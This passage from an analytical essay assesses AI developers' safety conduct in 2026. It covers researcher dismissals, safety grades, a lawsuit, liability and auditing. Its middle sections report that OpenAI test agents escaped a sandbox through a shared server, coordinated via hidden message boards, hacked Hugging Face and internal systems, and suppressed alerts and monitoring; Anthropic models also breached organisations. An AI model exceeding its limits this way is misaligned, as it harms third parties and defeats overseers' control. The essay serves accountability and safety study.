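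The researchers answered in an open letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three also feared that how OpenAI spoke about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

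On 9 October OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and promised that within weeks it would announce contracts with outside safety assessors. The Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which doesn't specify the further breach.

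There isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right. All three had been posting about the dangers of AI for weeks, and Korbak had criticised OpenAI by name. If the company had wanted to punish dissent, it could have acted earlier, though it may have been waiting for a better reason. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break an information rule for the sake of safety. OpenAI also has good reason to control information, since details of how its agents escaped could help someone else repeat the attack.

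In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on Superalignment, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said that warning the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

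Whatever the motive in these cases, OpenAI researchers may now hesitate to share useful information with outside investigators. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because they know in advance which reports the rules protect. OpenAI could give its staff similar certainty by publishing what they may tell an assessor such as METR without permission.

### A favourable account, and how to weigh testimony

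Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, described it much more warmly in his blog post *Reflections on OpenAI*. He wrote that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing, and that staff could act on a good idea without waiting for permission. He thought outsiders underestimated how much safety work went on. Most of it dealt with practical risks such as abuse and biological weapons, and less of it with scenarios such as AI systems seeking power. He also wrote that his team built and launched Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks, often working until around midnight.

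French-Owen admired OpenAI's pace, while Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and thought this dangerous. Because they have opposite attitudes to the company, their agreement that it works extremely fast is better evidence than agreement between two critics would be. They disagree about whether work at that speed can be careful enough. French-Owen's praise for his colleagues' intentions doesn't resolve Robinson's concern, since well-meaning people can easily be overconfident.

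Rapid hiring helps explain why Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. According to French-Owen's post, the company grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 people during his year there, and he was already among the longest-serving 30 per cent when he left. Robinson's remark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most of his colleagues had resigned.

People who leave are not a random sample of employees, and those who write essays about leaving are even less representative. If one in 500 employees at a very careful company resigned in public protest each year, a company with 5,000 employees would have ten such resignations a year, enough for a headline nearly every month. The number of protests therefore means little unless we know how many there would be at a careful company of the same size. The people who stay are no more neutral, since they hold shares that would lose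 value if customers or regulators became alarmed. French-Owen had also left, on good terms.

Several independent witnesses to the same specific practice are much harder to dismiss than one. If three people each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but still 20 per cent if they all heard the story from the same colleague. Former safety researchers often know each other and read the same arguments, so their shared view that AI is extremely dangerous is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The exit agreements are the strongest case against OpenAI because Kokotajlo's account was specific, he risked most of his wealth to give it, and documents confirmed it. The next strongest is Leike's complaint about computing power, which unnamed colleagues supported. Robinson's experience qualifies him to judge whether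 OpenAI's culture is "broken", but that is a broader judgement that no document could confirm.

### Grades from outside reviewers

Outside assessments avoid some of these problems by using the same questions for every company. The best-known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence about nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered, and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains.

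Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who leads a safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They graded against fixed standards, not on a curve. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

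| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D | C− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
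| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

The items closest to safety culture are in the governance and accountability domain, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees feel safe using it. The institute called the quality of Meta's written policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which had answered the questionnaire for earlier editions but not for this one.

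Some of the recommendations concern who can stop a launch. The institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews risks. The institute could not tell which body, if any, could halt a release at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement. The US Navy, by comparison, lets any of three offices stop the certification of a submarine. Anthropic received the highest governance grade, a B, but the institute also told the company to restore its earlier promise to pause.

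The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. A company with careful habits would do badly if it published little, and a company whose managers ignored test results would still do well if it described the tests in detail. The ten indicators in the information-sharing domain are almost entirely about disclosure and public positions. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's questionnaire, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. Judging by the letter grades, leaving out this domain would lower every company's score a little, but the top four would stay in the same order.

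Other indicators measure conduct more directly. The current harms domain includes independent tests of model behavior, known incidents, and the companies' responses to them. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, although reviewers learn about most of them from the companies. The institute judged OpenAI the strongest in that domain. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

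One failure doesn't show that the grade was wrong, since the reviewers were comparing OpenAI with other developers, not certifying its containment. The Standard reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies with the best grades, have been involved in further security incidents since July. These companies also have some of the most capable models, and they test and publish more than most. The hospital units where nurses felt free to speak recorded more errors than the others, and the companies with the lowest grades may appear to have few incidents because their staff feel less free to speak.

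## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show about the developers' conduct?

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. This attack is a good case for the four questions about recklessness because the public record of it is unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

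### The warnings before the attack

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test so that the models wouldn't refuse to hack. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through a shared internal server, and they used that server to get out of the sandbox.

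The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers with its safeguards on, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage. Such persistence is dangerous when an agent has an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

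Signs of trouble appeared in the spring. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files from the internet but had no permitted way to reach them, so it tried to get online through the shared server. It failed, but within days other agents were using the server to leave notes for each other. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and noticed that agents were getting online when they shouldn't.

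On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. The on-call staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using a server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. Staff who investigated on 5 July found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported one to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again.

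### An attack that ended before OpenAI noticed it

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued the attack until 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from each other, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some joined even though they had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will stay within a limit just because it recognises the limit.

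Hugging Face itself detected the intruder. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that the company reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's security tool flagged agents that were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While investigating, OpenAI's staff found access details for Hugging Face among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those access details after its own break-in. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and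 announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to respond came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and eight weeks after agents first got online through the server. It concerned a different break-in. OpenAI conceded in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

### How much the reports can establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They accepted no payment but used free computing credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that they made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging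 developers from inviting outsiders in future, though they stand by their findings. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, which METR says could take weeks or months.

The joint report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not examine the events in May or how OpenAI responded to the attack. The account of who at the company knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's admissions are fairly reliable, because a company has little reason to invent a decision as embarrassing as the one on 27 June, but its explanations need more caution. For instance, it describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", although agents had been getting around the same server's restrictions since May.

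### Was OpenAI reckless?

The risk was serious because OpenAI was running thousands of skilled hacking agents with reduced safeguards, and any computer on the internet could become a target if they got out. The limited harm they did at Hugging Face doesn't show that the risk was small beforehand.

OpenAI could also have taken more precautions. It already used software to check the written reasoning of its staff's coding agents, but it had mostly not extended these checks to research. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the test, OpenAI had to switch off safeguards that would have stopped the models from hacking, but it could have read their reasoning without changing the result. It could also have cut off the shared server on 7 July, as it did on 20 July, although this would have delayed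 other research.

The benefit of going ahead is harder to judge. Customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had a good reason to find out quickly how dangerous it could be. That reason hardly applies to a research model that only a few employees used. Postponing its test for some weeks would have slowed OpenAI down, but it is hard to see who else would have suffered.

The hardest question is what OpenAI knew, because the knowledge was scattered among its staff. One team knew in May that agents had got online, the on-call staff knew in June about the message board, and the responders knew in July that the server's administrator controls had been compromised. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance when they dealt with the broken server. Similarly, the temperature warning from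 the January 1985 shuttle flight never reached NASA's top review. If OpenAI's account is right, perhaps nobody there consciously accepted the whole risk, and the company was negligent rather than reckless.

The advice on 27 June is harder to defend than most missed warnings. Security staff see many false alarms, and hindsight makes the real ones look obvious, but in this case the staff had worked out what the agents were doing and thought it could continue. This looks like the normalisation of deviance. They may have believed the sandbox would still keep the agents off the internet, which would be a careless mistake. If any of them knew that agents had already got online in May, the advice was closer to recklessness.

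Restarting the tests on 7 July was a more understandable mistake, because OpenAI thought it had fixed the fault and wasn't consciously ignoring it. But it had repaired only the server, not the model. The research model had been trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and its agents soon built a new message board on the new server. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and that they did so increasingly as training went on. Since OpenAI learned this only afterwards, it is evidence of poor supervision, not of knowingly taking a risk.

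### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a harsher view. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims.

One claim is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs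 its social value. This argument is close to the fourth question about recklessness.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The court order would probably matter much more than these penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

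No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if California wins, that may not establish that OpenAI was reckless, because the state can generally win an unfair competition case without proving intent. The complaint also leaves the question open, because it alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign that one has understood is reckless, while missing it is at most negligent. In his newsletter the following Sunday, Bonta made the stronger claim that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as quoted in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

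#### The charge about OpenAI's culture

Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A court could check those two allegations against company documents.

OpenAI's two-day turnaround in July is consistent with the culture of haste that David Robinson had described from inside the company. But a company that cared about safety could have missed the same warnings because its teams communicated poorly. Pressure to launch a product is also not an obvious explanation, because the research model was not a product. If haste was the cause, it more likely came from a general habit of moving fast in research.

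After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If those researchers asked for better monitoring before July and managers refused because it would slow the work, that would be strong evidence for Bonta's charge and for recklessness. If the researchers reached this opinion only after the attack, the admission adds little evidence for either.

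#### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). These incidents are cases that OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks, and many may have been much less serious.

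How often agents did not escape is also unclear. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July ExploitGym experiments alone, so 80 losses of control could be a small share of all its tests. Even a small share would not be reassuring if one of the 80 could involve 700 agents.

How much blame OpenAI deserves depends most on when it learned of these cases. If it had recognised 30 of them by 7 July, restarting the tests that day was much worse than the public record suggests. But OpenAI has said that it reviewed millions of training and test runs after the attack, and it may have found nearly all of the 80 then. In that case, the number shows how poor its monitoring had been but is little evidence of what it knew in July. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give him detailed information about the full set of incidents. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office and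 will continue to.

Other states are investigating too. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and a coalition of attorneys general has demanded more information. Some of their public statements are inaccurate. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the experimental model as "released" in July, but OpenAI says it has only used that model internally.

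### The Australian Medicare case

OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, after the first escapes in May and before the alert of 27 June. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI took part of those 84 days to discover the access, and it may then have taken more time to report it. According to the complaint, OpenAI and outsiders identified this kind of access to foreign health databases only after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI apparently did not know about it for at least the first three and a half weeks. That part of the delay fits the weak monitoring that allowed the July attack, and it points to negligence.

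The remaining eight weeks or so are harder to judge because the date OpenAI discovered the access is unknown. If it was 8 September, OpenAI told the government promptly. If OpenAI found the access in late July and waited until September, it knowingly left Australian officials unable to check what had happened to sensitive data or to close the gap. Only a phone call was needed at that stage, and delaying it had no obvious benefit to the public, so a long silence could be reckless even if the original access was an accident. OpenAI might have wanted to confirm the facts first, but it could have given a provisional warning, as it did with Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection.

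### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI answered the lawsuit by saying that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI companies have found. This is at least partly true. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The Standard counts Google among the companies whose models have been in security incidents since July.

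| Incident | When it occurred | When the developer detected it | When it was disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | Around the same time, by one team | August |
| OpenAI: Medicare in Australia | 18 June | After the attack on Hugging Face | To the Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July and by OpenAI on 21 July |
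| OpenAI: its own internal systems | 9–19 July | 19 July | August |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Meta: real systems hacked during tests | Before 26 August | By 26 August | By 26 August |
| Google: security incidents | Since July | Not established | By October |

Anthropic's incidents are the best documented of those outside OpenAI. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said that it had set up the tests wrongly and unintentionally given the models internet access.

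Hacking tests with an open internet connection are obviously risky, and the risk fell on organisations that had not agreed to it. Anthropic apparently did not know about the connection, so the evidence points to negligence rather than recklessness. Its mistake was in one way more basic than OpenAI's, because an engineer can check in minutes whether a test computer can reach the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. The problem at Anthropic may also have gone unnoticed for three months or more. But OpenAI had several warnings that its containment was failing, and no comparable warnings at Anthropic have come to light. If internal records showed that Anthropic's staff had seen their models online in the spring and let the tests continue, the two cases would look much more alike.

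There is too little evidence to answer the four questions for Meta or Google. Meta has acknowledged that its models hacked real systems, which shows that its containment failed. It is uncertain whether its managers had any warning or could easily have prevented the failure. The mention of Google does not even establish what kind of failure occurred.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI announced its own, and Meta's admission also came within weeks. The timing suggests OpenAI's announcement led the others to check their records. If so, the earlier incidents went undetected partly because nobody was looking for them. A developer that has reported no incidents may have contained its agents well, or may not have searched. OpenAI kept looking after July, found more cases, and disclosed six of them in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected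 or concerning" AI behavior*.

### Is a failure common to the industry an excuse?

If every frontier developer loses control of its agents in tests, the problem may be harder than any of them understood. A mistake that all competent people make is often an honest one, but a whole industry can also be careless. In 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the US east coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the two tugs' owners liable, because an industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap, available precaution.

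OpenAI's situation in July was similar, since it was already using software to monitor agents' reasoning elsewhere in the company. Other developers' failures make it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless about containment in general, but they don't explain why its staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI's reply therefore answers the charge that its culture is unusually bad better than the charge that it missed or ignored specific warnings.

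The complaint that California has singled out OpenAI may also be premature, since Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But OpenAI's concern about incentives is fair, because much of the evidence against it comes from its own published reports, and a developer that had kept quiet would be harder to sue. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry about discouraging companies from letting investigators in.

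Since July, developers have had much less reason to be surprised by such incidents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A manager who now ignores an alert like the one on 27 June will find it much harder to claim that she didn't understand the risk. OpenAI's staff responded differently when an agent in training got online on 20 September, and stopped the run, though slowly.

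## Can law and oversight change the developers' incentives?

A court can punish a developer after an accident, as California hopes to do with OpenAI. Lawmakers would rather change what developers do beforehand. To do that, a law has to affect something the developers' leaders care about, such as money, reputation or control.

### Liability and companies that cannot pay

Liability gives even leaders who care only about money a reason to be careful, but this incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could not pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care, buy too little insurance and do too many dangerous things.

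Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the price it set for its shares in November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The developer runs a 5 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. A $200 billion precaution would halve that risk, cutting the expected harm to society from $500 billion to $250 billion. But the developer can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so the precaution would cut its own expected liability by only $37.5 billion. It declines because the precaution costs more than that.

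The developer would change its mind only if a catastrophe could cost it at least $8 trillion. Governments sometimes deal with this problem by requiring insurance, because an insurer has good reason to charge careless customers more. Texas did something similar with oil and gas producers, some of which had escaped their clean-up costs by going bankrupt. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that the requirement substantially improved small producers' environmental record, and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records. Insurers could afford those clean-ups, but they might not be able to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

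The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers extra when a small accident reveals a large danger. In the example, the same carelessness might also create a 50 per cent chance of a minor accident instead of the catastrophe. The developer could not pay $8.5 trillion of the catastrophe's cost, which at a 5 per cent risk is $425 billion in expected harm. If a court added $850 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer would expect to pay that $425 billion too. Halving both risks would then save the developer $250 billion, as much as it saves society, so it would take the precaution. American courts would not award that much today, because the Supreme Court usually keeps punitive damages below ten times the ordinary damages.

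Liability influences companies that can afford to pay damages. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel estimated in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection then released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic chemicals. Liability probably does less to restrain someone who mainly wants to make a discovery or earn a place in history, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

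### Protecting employees who report danger

Employees often know about a danger long before it reaches a court. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously and tell their directors about these reports at least once a quarter.

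The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who notices that an agent has gained internet access. It also doesn't protect reports to journalists or nonprofit assessors, so it probably would not have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, which he says led OpenAI to dismiss him.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees who report to Congress and let them take complaints of retaliation to the Labor Department. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill, which would require whistleblower protection, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

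Protection from dismissal may not be enough for employees with a lot of money at stake. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that, among frauds at large US companies, employees exposed 41 per cent of those in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 per cent of those in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. SB 53 offers no reward. Gulf News reported that Anthropic's share sale made thousands of its employees millionaires. Any of them who exposed a serious danger could reduce the value of her own and her colleagues' shares.

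### Who chooses the auditor?

Audits can find problems without an employee having to risk her career by reporting them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should use private information to check developers' safety claims, and should examine how managers make decisions as well as the models. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second, where auditors would have more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to achieve the top two levels. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect more work if audits became common.

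Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory. The law is too new to have a record, but an experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence about what makes audits work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

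Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This rule will not be enough if developers also choose their evaluators, because a company can reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.

### OpenAI's four assessors

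OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports |
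| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and the scope of a second assessment is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The work lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's researchers but will publish some lessons |

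These agreements influence OpenAI mainly through its reputation. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Because Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, OpenAI has a reason to fix problems before a report comes out.

In September, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also said that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve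 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Assessors working under these terms could easily have missed some of the most important evidence about the Hugging Face attack. They might have found the agents' message board, but they would have needed to read internal messages or question the on-call team freely to learn why staff let the test continue on 27 June. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

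### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic expanded METR's access in October, giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers published, according to the same report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish.

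METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI was making its own development considerably faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give other developers "a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report but giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

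Publicity doesn't always encourage caution, because news that a company's AI is speeding up its own development may attract investors even as it worries safety researchers. Two weeks after METR's report, Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above its expected range of $70 to $78 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The report may not have affected the price, but it evidently didn't deter buyers.

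### Boards and trusts meant to restrain profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Directors of such companies must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This duty lets them choose safety over profit but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so people harmed by a company's AI cannot. Anthropic's stock market listing made such a lawsuit easier, because the shareholders suing a listed company need only $2 million worth of shares between them. In a private company they need 2 per cent of the shares, which would cost about $30 billion at Anthropic's November price.

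The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, elect and can remove most of its directors. The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can choose directors who might. Anthropic's seven founders together have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, so public shareholders cannot force the company to launch a model sooner.

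Anthropic's structure limits investors' influence much better than it limits the control of the founders, who own large stakes themselves. The company also used an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its for-profit company. A committee of the foundation's board oversees safety at both, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, this committee can halt a release, and directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance profit and safety. But most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it stands to lose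 a great deal if the company slows down, whereas Anthropic's trust has no financial stake.

Neither structure has yet shown that it can enforce a costly pause. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back, and Anthropic's trust did not stop the company from dropping its promise to pause. Investors do not seem to expect much sacrifice. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public duty might make some of them value the shares less, but the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day. This is weak evidence, because enthusiasm for AI could easily have outweighed that concern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised the same day that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to make its models safe and would not give in to business pressure. If he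 broke that promise, the trust's directors would be among the few people able to stop him.

### Agreements to slow down

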